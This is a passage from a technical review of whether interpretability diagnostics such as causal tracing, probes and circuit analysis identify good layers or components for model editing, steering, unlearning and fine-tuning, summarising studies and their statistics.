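Choosing layers with a diagnostic assumes that the place where a model holds or uses some information is a good place to change it. The best-known evidence against this assumption comes from model editing, which changes individual facts in a trained model, such as making it place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. Each edit is small, so researchers can repeat it at many layers for hundreds of facts and check whether a diagnostic picks the layers where the edits work.

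### Causal tracing

ROME, an editing method that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes one weight matrix in the MLP of one layer. They chose the layer with causal tracing, which Zhang, Xie and Zhang also used to design L2-LoRA. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the procedure is:

1. Run the model normally, save its activations and record the probability of "Seattle". In one example this is 0.923.
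2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"). The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one token and one layer, put back the activation saved in step 1. Let the later layers run as usual.
4. Record how much of the lost probability returns, then repeat for every token and layer.

The result for each position is

tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_clean − p_noisy)

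An effect of 0 means that restoring the activation made no difference, and 1 means that it recovered the full probability. If restoring the activation raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.47, the effect would be about 0.51.

Restoring a single MLP output usually has little effect, so researchers restore several neighbouring layers together, often five or ten. The method therefore gives only a rough idea of how much each layer matters. In GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, the average effect over many facts was largest in the early layers, and ROME edits layer 6 by default.

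### 652 facts in GPT-J

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether these traces predict where an edit will succeed. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J already knew, then used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, trying nine different layers between the first and the last. They scored each edit by

(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new answer.

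Facts with stronger traces at layer 6 were no easier to edit there, although they should be if editing works best where the model stores a fact. The correlation between trace strength and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. Many facts had their strongest traces at layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit, yet ROME could still change them at layer 6.

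Hase and colleagues also used regression to predict each edit's score. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so most of the variance behind the 94.7% figure must come from failures at the last layer. An editor did not have to choose the layer carefully, because a fixed default worked well and so did almost any other layer. This left very little for tracing to predict.

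Other experiments by Hase and colleagues had more variation to explain. They fine-tuned one layer or five adjacent layers on a single fact, with a limit on how far each weight could move, and they changed the goal of the edit:

- Error injection replaces the fact with a false one, as before.
- Fact erasure lowers the probability of the true answer.
- Fact amplification raises it.
- Fact forcing adds noise to the subject, as in causal tracing, and trains the model to give the true answer anyway.

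The table shows how much of the variance in edit success each regression explained.

| Goal | Method | Tracing alone (%) | Layer alone (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | ROME | 1.6 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Error injection | Fine-tuning, one layer | 6.2 | 75.6 | 75.8 |
| Fact erasure | Fine-tuning, one layer | 2.8 | 64.3 | 64.6 |
| Fact amplification | Fine-tuning, one layer | 1.4 | 38.3 | 39.3 |
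| Fact forcing | Fine-tuning, one layer | 10.4 | 69.7 | 72.4 |
| Fact forcing | Fine-tuning, five layers | 10.0 | 63.4 | 66.6 |

Tracing helped most with fact forcing, where it added about 3 points. Fact forcing has little practical use, and even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer would work better than using the traces to choose one. The conclusion also held for a second dataset, a second model (GPT2-XL), and a version of the diagnostic that zeroes activations instead of restoring them. It held even for the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, so the spread of most facts across the network does not fully explain the result.

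The gap between the last two columns shows how much a fact's own trace adds once the layer is known. Someone choosing layers for a whole dataset needs to know something slightly different: whether the average trace points to good layers. The "tracing alone" column is more relevant to that because it includes differences between layers, but its figures are also low.

Traces for a single fact may also change with its phrasing. In an example from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), three phrasings of the Eiffel Tower's location led to layers 16, 12 and 20. This is an isolated example, but a method that gives a different layer for each phrasing can't reliably pick one layer to edit.

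### Average traces in diffusion language models

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared average traces with average editing success in masked diffusion models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps instead of writing one token after another. To measure editing success, they moved a window of four adjacent layers through each model and edited 500 facts at every position.

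The rank correlation between tracing and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model, but only 0.33 in Dream, which has 7 billion parameters. Park and Jo also tried gradients and zeroing, and the results of both had correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with tracing in both models. Because the three diagnostics agreed with one another in Dream but matched the editing results poorly, agreement between diagnostics is weak evidence that they identify the best place to make a change.

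However, following the traces in Dream would still have led to a good edit. The correlation was low because editing also worked well in later layers where the traces were weak. With LoRA, passing over a later layer wastes compute if it would have worked just as well.

Park and Jo tried five windows of layers in each of three other diffusion models, using 100 facts. In each model, the worst window was within 10 points of the best. The choice of token mattered more. In DiffuGPT-m, the trace was strongest at the first token of the subject, but editing there succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 91% at the last token. Park and Jo chose the layers for all their main experiments by trying the edits directly.

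### Probes and steering

Steering changes a model's behaviour without training it, by adding a fixed vector to the running representation at a chosen layer. The vector might make the model's text more cheerful, for example. Researchers often choose the layer with the most accurate probe.

Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, tested this in three 24-layer speech-recognition models that make more mistakes for some groups of speakers than for others. They trained probes to detect a speaker's sex, age or accent, then added a vector that moved the activations towards those of a group with fewer errors.

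| Model and attribute | Rank correlation between probe accuracy and steering benefit | Best layer for probing | Best layer for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, sex | 0.004 | 9 | 23 |
| HuBERT, age | 0.64 | 13 | 12 |

The probe would have been a good guide for HuBERT, but it would have led an engineer to the wrong half of the network for Whisper. These correlations are hard to interpret because steering barely worked. None of the 22 follow-up runs reduced the share of wrong words by more than 0.7 percentage points, so much of the difference between layers could be noise, which no diagnostic can predict.

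The third model, Wav2Vec2, gave a more direct result. Steering raised the share of men's recordings that the next layer's probe classified as female from 8% to 99.9%, but it did not improve speech recognition, where the error rate went from 36.8% to 36.9%.

In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch in three models that handle text, sound and images. They trained probes to recognise emotions and steered the models towards joy. Depending on the model, the most accurate probe was 29% to 100% of the way through the network, while the best steering layer was 48% to 74% of the way through.

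The reported 26-fold advantage comes from comparing steering at four layers in the best region with steering at one layer, the best probe's. On Qwen2.5-Omni, steering four middle layers together raised the measured probability of joy by 0.55. Steering layer 18 alone raised it by 0.15, with a confidence interval that just includes zero. Steering layer 27, where the best probe was, raised it by 0.02, no more than a random vector did. Layer 27 is also the last layer (counting from zero), so no later layers could act on the change. The result is good evidence against steering at layer 27, but the advantage of steering a single middle layer is much less certain than the factor of 26 suggests.

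### Readable information without a usable handle

In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on both images and text. They found the direction that separates image activations from text activations and removed it while the models answered text-only questions. In Chameleon-7B, removing it at layer 5 lowered accuracy on navigation puzzles by 27.6 points but raised it on logic questions by 5.6 points.

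A probe trained to tell the navigation puzzles from the logic questions was 100% accurate at all 32 layers, because the two tasks use different words. Its accuracy therefore could not be used to identify the few layers where removing the direction had most of its effect.

BAGEL, which has separate paths for understanding and generating images, showed a different mismatch. On the understanding path, a probe restricted to the direction separating images from text was 73% accurate at layer 27, clearly better than probes on random directions. But removing that direction from the late layers did not selectively harm spatial reasoning. Removing the 16 main directions did more damage, but accuracy fell more on the logic tasks (32 points) than on the spatial tasks (20 points).

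Zhang, Wang and colleagues could read spatial information from the model with a probe. They used only navigation puzzles, so that the probe could not infer the answer from vocabulary. It could tell whether a route ended ahead of its starting point or behind it 82.5% of the time, compared with 67% for always guessing the more common answer. However, they found no direction, or small set of directions, whose removal affected spatial reasoning in particular. A nonlinear intervention might still find one.

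### Why the two can differ

Later layers can undo a change. *Stories in Space* (2026) describes steering a language model at layer 9, where probes worked well. The effect appeared at that layer but faded within a few more, and the model's behaviour didn't change. Steering a range of layers carried the effect through to the output. The effect of steering also faded in Wav2Vec2, where the share of recordings classified as female had returned to about 40% by the last layer, almost exactly the same as without steering.

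A lasting change isn't always useful either. In one Whisper experiment, the probe at the last layer still placed 97% of recordings in the target class with steering, compared with 5% without it, but the error rate fell by only 0.24 points. The vector changed something the probe could detect but that had little to do with recognising words.

Probes can also decode information that a model fails to use. Emu3, another of the models Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested, answered only 12–18% of the navigation puzzles correctly, although a probe could decode with 90% accuracy whether the route ended ahead or behind. Training the layer where the probe is most accurate might not help such a model if the problem is how later layers use the information.

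Hase and colleagues offer another hypothesis to explain their editing results. Information builds up gradually in the running representation, so an edit at one layer may override what five or ten other layers contributed, before or after it. Tracing a fact would then show which layers happen to carry it, though many others could have. But they point out that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so it ought to matter where information enters.

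Ablation can also mislead when a layer already works well. At layer 8 of Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the image–text direction cut accuracy on questions about coloured objects by 75.7 points, but strengthening it changed accuracy by no more than 1.2 points. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already uses the direction about as fully as it can.

Location may also matter less when the intervention is better. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) compared attention heads that seemed to control truthfulness with 16 random heads. The selected heads did far better when a simple fixed rule was used to change the heads' outputs, but the random heads often did just as well when the change was optimised for each set. Fine-tuning also optimises its changes, so it may compensate for a poor location too. But training does not always make up for a poor choice. Yin and colleagues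 also trained their head vectors, and on TruthfulQA the heads chosen by LoFiT still beat random ones by 6 points.

### Using a diagnostic to narrow the search

The usual reply is that a diagnostic is useful if it reduces the number of layers worth testing, even if it doesn't find the best one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues recommend using probes this way because a probe sweep needs much less compute than a sweep of interventions. In Chameleon-7B, a probe restricted to the image–text direction was accurate through the first 16 layers and much less accurate after that. Searching only those 16 would have halved the work and still found layer 5. Narrowing the search this way required knowing the direction first, because the ordinary probe was perfectly accurate at every layer.

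The reply also fits some of the other results. A shortlist based on tracing would have worked in LLaDA and Dream, and one based on probes would have worked for age in HuBERT. But a probe-based shortlist would have failed for sex in Whisper, where the best layer for probing was 14 layers away from the best layer for steering. A narrow shortlist is therefore risky unless someone also tests a few layers outside it.

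Tracing has also helped in some editing experiments. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that layers and words with larger tracing effects gave better and more specific edits. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared editing the traced layers of Gemma3 with simply editing its last three layers. The traced layers did better by less than half a point on the three main measures. They scored 75.0%, compared with 70.9%, on a stricter test of whether an edit generalises, but 17.4%, compared with 19.8%, on the matching test of whether it leaves other knowledge unchanged.

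The case for localisation is strongest when the aim is to erase information. A model can give a new answer while its weights still store the old one, which can then reappear when the question is worded differently. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that causal tracing tends to find the parts that extract a fact for the answer, rather than the MLPs that look it up. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, the researchers used probes and earlier circuit analysis to find the lookup layers, and changes made there were harder to get around. So a diagnostic that performs poorly for inserting facts might still help to remove them.

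In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) chose in advance which weights would store particular information. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, whom they divided into groups. Training on each group's details updated only a randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights, assigned to that group. Existing methods for erasing such details mostly changed the wrong weights, and the details could be recovered afterwards. A simple gradient method restricted to the right weights erased the details well, and the erasure resisted attempts to recover them.

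This is strong evidence that knowing the true location can help. It offers much less support for choosing layers by location. The selected weights were scattered at random through almost the whole network, so even perfect knowledge of where the details were would not have favoured one layer over another. The experiment also shows that the location is hard to find, since methods designed to locate knowledge missed it.

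### From editing and steering to fine-tuning

These results only partly apply to ordinary fine-tuning. Steering doesn't change any weights, so a layer where steering fails might still be a good layer to train. An edit usually changes one fact in one or a few layers, while fine-tuning uses thousands of examples to teach a skill or a style, often through adapters in many layers. Those layers can adjust to one another during training, which a fixed steering vector can't do.

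Tracing also added little in Hase and colleagues' fine-tuning runs. These runs are more relevant because they used an ordinary optimiser, but each trained on a single fact, so they are still far from a normal fine-tuning job.

*Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) comes closer, with 1,000 facts and a standard training procedure. The researchers trained 160 locations in LLaMA3-8B one at a time, covering five weight matrices in each of 32 layers. The model learned the new facts almost perfectly at nearly every location, and the result was the same in two other models. If training almost any single matrix is enough, a diagnostic can't do much to improve learning. Harder tasks leave more room for improvement, as in the perplexity tests by Zuo and colleagues, where training more layers helped a great deal.

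Where every location can learn the task, the choice may matter more for side effects. Hase and colleagues found that edits to later layers usually disturbed what the model wrote about the same subject less, although earlier layers were better for making the edit itself. Pang and colleagues' choice of layers also made little difference to maths but a larger one to how much commonsense ability the model kept. The best layer therefore depends on what the engineer counts as success. Causal tracing was little help here too, adding at most 2 points to predictions of whether an edit would disturb similar facts.

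The editing results also can't cancel out the positive evidence from fine-tuning itself, such as Zhang, Liu and Cheng's shuffling test of IFCLoRA's ranks.

*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) reports one of the few direct tests of whether a causal diagnostic can choose layers for fine-tuning. The researchers trained language-model agents from five model families on people's corrections of the agents' mistakes. They compared training every layer with training only the band of layers that causal measurements had linked to the mistakes. On a Qwen model, the band was layers 24 to 31, and training only those layers reduced the number of trainable parameters from 15 million to 3.3 million.

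The results were mixed, and the paper calls localised editing "neither miracle nor mirage". Training only the band would be preferable even if it just matched training every layer, because it takes less compute. But the paper compared it only with training every layer, not with training another band of the same size.

The researchers also wrote down two rules in advance for predicting when training the band would work. One was based on how deep in the network the causal effect peaked, and the other on how much the model's internal direction for the decision was mixed up with its writing style. Both rules failed on new model families.

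## Circuits that move during training

A diagnostic measures the model before training, but the engineer needs to choose the parts that will matter afterwards. If the model already does the task fairly well, the important parts may stay much the same. If the task is new, the mechanism for it may not exist yet, and the diagnostic can only rank the parts that produce the model's wrong answers. Training only those parts could then freeze others that the trained model would have relied on.

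In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined how serious this timing problem is. They fine-tuned all the weights of Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B for ten epochs and extracted the task's circuit 20 times per epoch. They used 15 datasets in their experiments. Most runs trained the model on a target task together with the science questions of OpenBookQA, which represented the abilities that training should preserve. The components in these circuits are single weight matrices inside attention heads and MLPs, so they are much smaller than layers.

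### Three measures of a changing circuit

Circuit distance adds up how much the causal effect of each connection has changed:

distance = sum over connections of |effect after − effect before|

An invented circuit with three connections shows how this works:

| Connection | Effect before | Effect after |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 to MLP | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Head 2 to MLP | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| MLP to output | 0.8 | 0.7 |

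The distance is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.1. Most of the computation that went through head 1 now goes through head 2. Freezing head 2 because of its low score would have prevented this shift.

Circuit stability measures whether different examples of a task lead to the same circuit. The researchers extract the circuit from two random samples, each a fifth of the data, and calculate the rank correlation between the connections' effects. If both samples rank the three connections in the same order, the stability is 1. If one sample swaps the two heads, it is 0.5. A low value suggests that the model does not yet use one consistent method for the task.

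Circuit conflict counts clashes between what two tasks require. If the target task requires head 1 and the other task can use either head 1 or head 3, they do not clash, even though head 1 belongs to both circuits. They clash if the other task can use only head 1. The researchers write both circuits as logical clauses, and a solver finds the smallest set of clauses that cannot all hold.

### How far the circuits moved

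The circuits moved on every task. The table gives distances for Mistral-7B in units of 0.00001. The last three rows use only examples the model answered correctly before training.

| Task | Accuracy before training | Attention distance | MLP distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical agreement | Below 40% | 1.89 | 0.98 |
| Arithmetic | Below 40% | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| Boolean logic | Below 40% | 1.35 | 1.11 |
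| Sentiment | Above 70% | 1.12 | 0.66 |
| Winogrande (what a gap in a sentence refers to) | Above 70% | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Gender ("he" or "she" to match a name) | Above 70% | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Sentiment | 100% | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| Winogrande | 100% | 1.06 | 0.82 |
| Gender | 100% | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Attention circuits moved furthest on tasks the model initially did poorly on, which supports the worry about new tasks. They also moved on examples the model had already mastered, but accuracy on those examples fell by 3 to 7 points during training, so some of that movement may reflect damage to the skill.

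Attention moved more than the MLPs in seven of the nine rows, with Gender as the exception. Chen, Chen and colleagues suggest that MLPs are harder to shift because they have more parameters. The difference could also come from the distance measure, which is a sum over connections. These models have thousands of attention components but only a few dozen MLP components, so attention has many more connections. The paper describes a correction for the size of the effects but none for the number of connections. Stability doesn't have this problem, and it was higher for MLPs in all nine rows, so attention circuits are probably less settled than MLP circuits.

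The size of these movements is harder to judge. The researchers don't report the distance between repeated measurements of an unchanged model, which would show how much is noise. They also don't report distances by layer. A layer of Mistral-7B contains more than a hundred of these components, and a function can move from one head to another within a layer without making that layer a worse choice for training.

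### Training with and without localisation

The next experiment compared three ways of training Mistral-7B: updating the whole model, updating 800 components chosen from the circuit before training, and updating 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLP matrices. On arithmetic, updating either set of 800 worked better than updating the whole model, but the circuit components had no clear advantage over the random ones. With 500 to 4,000 components, accuracy was 71–76% for those chosen from the circuit and 72–75% for those chosen at random.

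Chen, Chen and colleagues conclude that the benefit came from training fewer parameters. Their account of the baseline is confusing, because they write that arithmetic accuracy never rose above its level before training, but elsewhere report a 33-point gain from training the whole model on the same task.

The experiment also can't show whether localisation protects other abilities, because the trained models scored near chance on OpenBookQA. Their accuracy was 24–27% for every number of components updated and both ways of choosing them, and guessing among the four options would score 25%.

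### Knowledge tasks and skill tasks

Several studies of fact editing and unlearning (removing information from a model) have found that localised training works better than training randomly chosen parts. Chen, Chen and colleagues call this an "illusion of effectiveness". In their view, facts depend mainly on MLPs, whose circuits change slowly, so a circuit found before training happens to remain a fair guide to what to train. Skills depend more on attention, where such a circuit soon goes out of date.

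They tested this by making Mistral-7B unlearn WMDP-Bio (a set of biology questions) and induction (the skill of continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text). "Forgotten" is 100% minus accuracy on the unlearned task, and "kept" is accuracy on OpenBookQA.

| Components trained | Biology: forgotten (%) | Biology: kept (%) | Induction: forgotten (%) | Induction: kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
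| All | 68.5 | 46.7 | 87.3 | 32.4 |
| Random | 71.6 | 44.1 | 95.2 | 35.9 |
| Chosen from the circuit | 73.6 | 45.7 | 95.5 | 36.7 |

The circuit's advantage over random was 2.0 and 1.6 points for biology, and 0.3 and 0.8 points for induction. This matches the prediction, but the differences are small and there is only one task of each kind. In a related experiment that trained on induction alone, accuracy often jumped by more than 20 points from one epoch to the next, so a 2-point gap is weak evidence.

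Results from other groups fit the explanation badly. Causal tracing was a poor guide to where Hase and colleagues' edits to facts would work. IFCLoRA used the frozen model to choose ranks for attention matrices, and on maths problems those ranks did better than the same ranks shuffled. If the explanation were right, tracing should have done better and IFCLoRA worse.

### Evidence that much of the circuit survives

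*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) reports much less change. The researchers studied entity tracking, in which a model reads which object is in each of seven boxes and then has to name the contents of one box. In Llama-7B, 72 attention heads reproduced the full model's 66% accuracy when the researchers replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages.

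In three fine-tuned versions of the model, the same 72 heads alone reached 88–97% of each version's full accuracy, while random sets of heads scored close to zero. In the two versions trained on arithmetic, full accuracy on the box task had risen to 82%, and the 72 heads alone reached 72–73%, which was higher than the full accuracy of the original model.

The old circuit was still in use after training, but it was incomplete. The circuits extracted from the two arithmetic models had about 175 heads and roughly contained the original 72, so a diagnostic run before training would have missed about a hundred heads that the trained models used. The experiment doesn't show whether freezing those heads would have hurt performance. Llama-7B could also already do the task before training, which makes this an easier case than learning a new skill.

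Wang, Hu and colleagues, who developed CircuitLoRA, examined a harder case, using five kinds of maths exercise on which Pythia-1.4B scored only 16–40% before training. The circuit's components mostly stayed the same, but the connections between them changed two to three times as much as the components did. New components appeared mainly in the middle and later layers, and the changes became smaller as training continued. The components' relative stability is mildly reassuring, because engineers choose which components to train, not which connections.

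The ranking of whole layers seems even more stable. Zuo and colleagues ranked 24 layers by ablation score before and after LoRA training. The two rankings shared five of their top seven layers and nine or ten of their top twelve, where chance would give about two and six. The timing problem is therefore probably worse when choosing individual heads than when choosing layers, though full-weight training might change the layer ranking more than LoRA does.

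### Forecasting the later circuit

Chen, Chen and colleagues also tried choosing components from the circuit of a model that had finished training. On arithmetic, this worked better than using the original circuit, which supports their view of the timing problem. But like CircuitLoRA, this method needs a complete training run first.

Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, try to forecast that later circuit from a very short trial run. All three also worked on *Navigating by Old Maps*, so the remedy comes from the same people as the diagnosis. The method has five steps:

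1. Use attribution patching to score every component of the original model. If θ stands for the model's weights, call a component's score E(θ).
2. Fine-tune the model on 1% of the data for one epoch, at 1% of the normal learning rate. Call the resulting small change in the weights Δθ.
3. Estimate how quickly each score changes as the weights move in that direction. If S(θ) is the gradient of the score with respect to the weights, the score after the trial run is about E(θ) + S(θ)·Δθ.
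4. Assume that full training continues in the same direction, K times as far. Average the rates of change at the two ends:

   forecast = E(θ) + ½[S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)]·KΔθ

5. Repeat with ten random values of K and average the forecasts.

Suppose component A scores 0.10 in the original model and component B scores 0.15. The trial run raises A's score by 0.001 and leaves B's unchanged. If K is 50 and A's score would be rising by 0.003 per step by the last step, its average rate is 0.002 per step. The forecast for A is then 0.10 + 50 × 0.002 = 0.20, which is higher than B's. Scoring the model right after the trial run would still rank B first, by 0.15 to 0.101.

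The assumption that training follows a straight line is strong. If it holds, a more direct method is to set the weights to θ + KΔθ and run ordinary attribution patching on that model. The formula in step 4 only approximates the change in score between θ and θ + KΔθ. Chen, Zhu and Wang don't report a comparison of the two methods.

Choosing the range for K is awkward too. In the experiments, values up to 10 suited tasks the model could already do, and values from 10 to 80 suited tasks it could not. But these ranges came from comparing the forecasts with the circuit of a fully fine-tuned model, which the method is supposed to make unnecessary. The exact value may not matter much, though, since using a single random K from the range lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.2 points on the three tasks checked.

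### Results of the forecast

Chen, Zhu and Wang used the forecast in two training methods. The first trains only the highest-scoring 20% of individual weights. The second adds LoRA adapters to the weight matrices and gives them ranks from 1 to 32 according to their scores, with an average of 8. Neither method selects layers, and the second still needs a full backward pass.

The table shows accuracy on Mistral-7B. Arithmetic covers problems with numbers of two to five digits.

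| How the scores were chosen | Weights: Boolean (%) | Weights: arithmetic (%) | LoRA: Boolean (%) | LoRA: arithmetic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No localisation | 69.3 | 15.7 | 99.7 | 71.8 |
| Random | 88.3 | 43.8 | 99.6 | 76.4 |
| Original model | 87.5 | 55.8 | 99.8 | 83.5 |
| After the trial run | 92.8 | 87.2 | 99.96 | 99.6 |
| Forecast | 98.5 | 98.8 | 100 | 100 |

The paper also reports results on language understanding, but the same method scores exactly 10 points higher in this comparison than in the paper's main results, so the comparison is hard to use.

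The LoRA results suggest that a short trial run is nearly enough by itself. On arithmetic, scoring the model after the trial run gave 16.1 of the 16.5 points that the forecast gained over scoring the original model. The extrapolation helped more when training individual weights, where it added nearly 12 points on arithmetic. As the problems got harder, with up to seven digits or six operations, the trial run's advantage shrank quickly, while the forecast's held up well.

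Chen, Zhu and Wang tested LLaMA-2-13B and Qwen3-30B on problems with five or six operations, and their method again gave the best accuracy. The time needed to choose the components grew faster than model size.

These gains depend on weak baselines. The arithmetic problems have seven answer options, so full fine-tuning's 15.7% is barely better than guessing. A 7-billion-parameter model should be able to learn from 10,000 examples of such problems, so something probably went wrong in training. Every run used a learning rate of 0.00001. For LoRA, that is a tenth of the rate used by Zuo and colleagues, and Thinking Machines found that LoRA needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning. At such a low rate, a method that favours fast-learning components has a large advantage that might shrink with proper tuning.

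The results also conflict with *Navigating by Old Maps*. Using scores from the original model to choose what to train beat choosing at random by 12 points on arithmetic when training the weights directly, and by 7 with LoRA. In the earlier paper, the same kind of choice had no clear advantage over random on arithmetic in the same model. The two papers use different arithmetic questions and training procedures, so both results could be right, but then the earlier paper's conclusion about static localisation is too broad.

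Every task had a one-token answer, which makes circuits easier to extract. Chen, Zhu and Wang acknowledge that this is unlike most fine-tuning, where models learn to write long responses.

### Whether the forecast is still interpretation

The forecast starts from attribution patching, an interpretability method. But even for the top-ranked components, the score from the original model was at least ten times smaller than the estimated change in that score. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on the change predicted from gradients, so in practice the forecast is closer to a gradient method than to a reading of the existing circuit.

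It is also not very good at predicting the final circuit. Chen, Zhu and Wang compared the top 50 components with those of a fully fine-tuned model on four tasks:

| Scores from | Induction (%) | Gender (%) | Indirect objects (%) | Docstrings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22 | 18 | 20 | 24 |
| After the trial run | 18 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Forecast | 28 | 36 | 32 | 28 |

The forecast did best on every task, but still missed about two thirds of the components. Scores taken after the trial run predicted the final circuit no better than scores from the original model; both averaged 21%. On arithmetic, however, the scores taken after the trial run were much better for choosing which components to train. This weakly suggests that a good choice of components doesn't have to match the final circuit, though the tasks differ. The trial run may work because it shows which components learn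 quickly.

A simple test would be to rank the components by how much their weights changed in the trial run, then train them in the same way. If that worked as well, the causal scores would be unnecessary. Chen, Zhu and Wang compared their method with two published gradient methods, which scored 24% and 66% on arithmetic, but neither used this trial run.

### Short trial runs in another group's work

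In *TRACE*, Han, Liang and colleagues (2026) use a trial run as the whole diagnostic, without circuits or extrapolation. They aim to train a model on maths, medicine and code in turn without losing the earlier skills. For each task, they fine-tune the original model for one epoch and score the weights by how far they moved and how sensitive the error is to them. They then discard the trial model and train only the top-scoring 5% of weights. A second version selects the weights whose updates differ most in direction from the updates for the other tasks.

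On LLaMA3-8B, average accuracy over the three tasks was 58.1% with the first version and 63.3% with the second. Training all the weights on one task after another gave 27.5%, and doing the same with LoRA gave 46.3%. These are large gains, but the study did not include a comparison with training a random 5% of the weights. When Han and colleagues trained 40% or more of the weights, accuracy fell below the best of the other methods, so much of the benefit may come from training so few weights.

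Longer trial runs made the choice worse. As the trial run went from one to two to three epochs, the first version's average fell from 58.1% to 55.9% to 52.9%, and the second's fell from 63.3% to 60.8% to 58.7%. Similarly, Chen, Zhu and Wang predicted the final circuit better from a trial run on 1% of the data than from one on 10% or 20%. The evidence from *TRACE* is modest, because the first version's average ranged from 53.0% to 62.3% depending on the order of the three tasks.

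If the main run lasts three epochs, a trial run of one epoch of full training adds about a third to its compute, while a trial run of one pass over 1% of the data adds about 0.3%. Both trials update all the weights, so they need much more memory than LoRA.

Another way to deal with moving circuits is to measure them again during training. Lee and colleagues recompute their relative gradient norm at every epoch. Zuo and colleagues suggest repeating their ablation scores every few epochs, but they haven't tested this. If one ablation sweep takes 3.7% as much as the main run, three would take about 11%.

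## Testing whether a diagnostic helps

A diagnostic's scores can't show whether the layers it picks are better than those a simple rule would pick. That takes training runs. A sound test has six steps:

1. Train each layer or block of a small model by itself, and check whether the diagnostic ranks them in the right order.
2. Train the chosen set and compare it with every layer, the simple rules and many random sets of the same size, at a matched budget and with a learning rate tuned for each.
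3. Repeat with different training seeds and different calibration inputs.
4. Apply the rule to tasks and models that played no part in its design.
5. Measure what else the model lost, including its safety behaviour.
6. Add the cost of the diagnostic itself.

### Measuring the gain from each layer

The direct way to measure a layer's value is to train it alone and record how much the task score improves. Repeating this for every layer is practical on a small model. With 16 layers, it takes 392 units of compute per example, about 12 times as much as training with LoRA in every layer. Pang and colleagues did this with Llama-3.2-1B and found that training some layers improved maths scores more, while training others lowered commonsense scores more.

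The next step is to compute the rank correlation between these gains and the diagnostic's scores. Pang and colleagues emphasise correlations of −0.76 to −0.91, but these are between input-output similarity and Fisher scores. Both are diagnostics, so the correlations show that one can replace the other, but not that either predicts the gain from training.

The correlation between a diagnostic's scores and the gains from training has to be calculated separately for each task. Suppose a diagnostic gives three layers scores of 1, 2 and 3 on an easy task, and training them gains 3, 2 and 1 points. On a harder task, the scores are 11, 12 and 13, and the gains are 13, 12 and 11. The diagnostic ranks the layers backwards on both tasks, so the correlation within each is −1. Pooling the six results gives +0.95, because the scores and gains are both higher on the harder task. Syed and colleagues found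 that their scores explain 89% of the variance in measured cost across all conditions in their robot models. They warn that this overstates how well the diagnostic separates regions within one setting, and they also report the correlation within each setting.

The measured gains contain noise too. If the gains from two repeats of the single-layer runs have a correlation of only 0.64, even a diagnostic that matched the true gains exactly would have a correlation of about 0.8 (the square root of 0.64) with the gains from either repeat. Without repeats, a correlation of 0.6 between the diagnostic and the measured gains could be due to either a mediocre diagnostic or a noisy measurement.

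### Comparing sets of layers

Layers that score well individually may not work well as a set, since two of them may correct the same errors. A test of the diagnostic therefore needs to compare its whole set of layers with more than one random set. If the diagnostic is no better than chance, its set will beat a single random set half the time, but it has only a 1-in-20 probability of beating all 19 random sets in a larger comparison.

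The results of random allocation can vary a lot. For the largest robot model, Syed and colleagues report a standard error of 7.7 points over five seeds with random allocation, compared with 1.3 with the diagnostic. If that error comes from differences between the five runs, individual random allocations have a standard deviation of about 17 points, so a single lucky draw could have matched the diagnostic.

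When training time matters, the random sets should also have the same lowest layer as the chosen set. Otherwise the random and chosen sets need different amounts of compute, even if they have the same number of layers.

Matching the number of parameters does not isolate the effect of choosing layers. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, Adaptive-LoRA with rank 16 in 8 layers has about 0.85 million parameters. The nearest full-depth setting that Zuo and colleagues tested, rank 4 in all 28 layers, has 0.75 million. Adaptive-LoRA scores 59.1% and the full-depth setting 48.5%, so matching parameters raises Adaptive-LoRA's lead from 2.2 points to 10.6. But the adapters also differ in rank, and Zuo and colleagues used one learning rate throughout, which may have suited rank 16 much better than rank 4.

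A separate learning-rate search for each set would help to settle this. The search should use validation data so that the test scores don't affect the choice of rate. *Aletheia* uses the same optimiser settings for its selected half of the layers and for LoRA in every layer, though it includes a compute-matched comparison with 250 training steps instead of 200. Syed and colleagues scored every method at its best validation checkpoint, which is useful because a larger adapter may start to overfit earlier.

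### Regret

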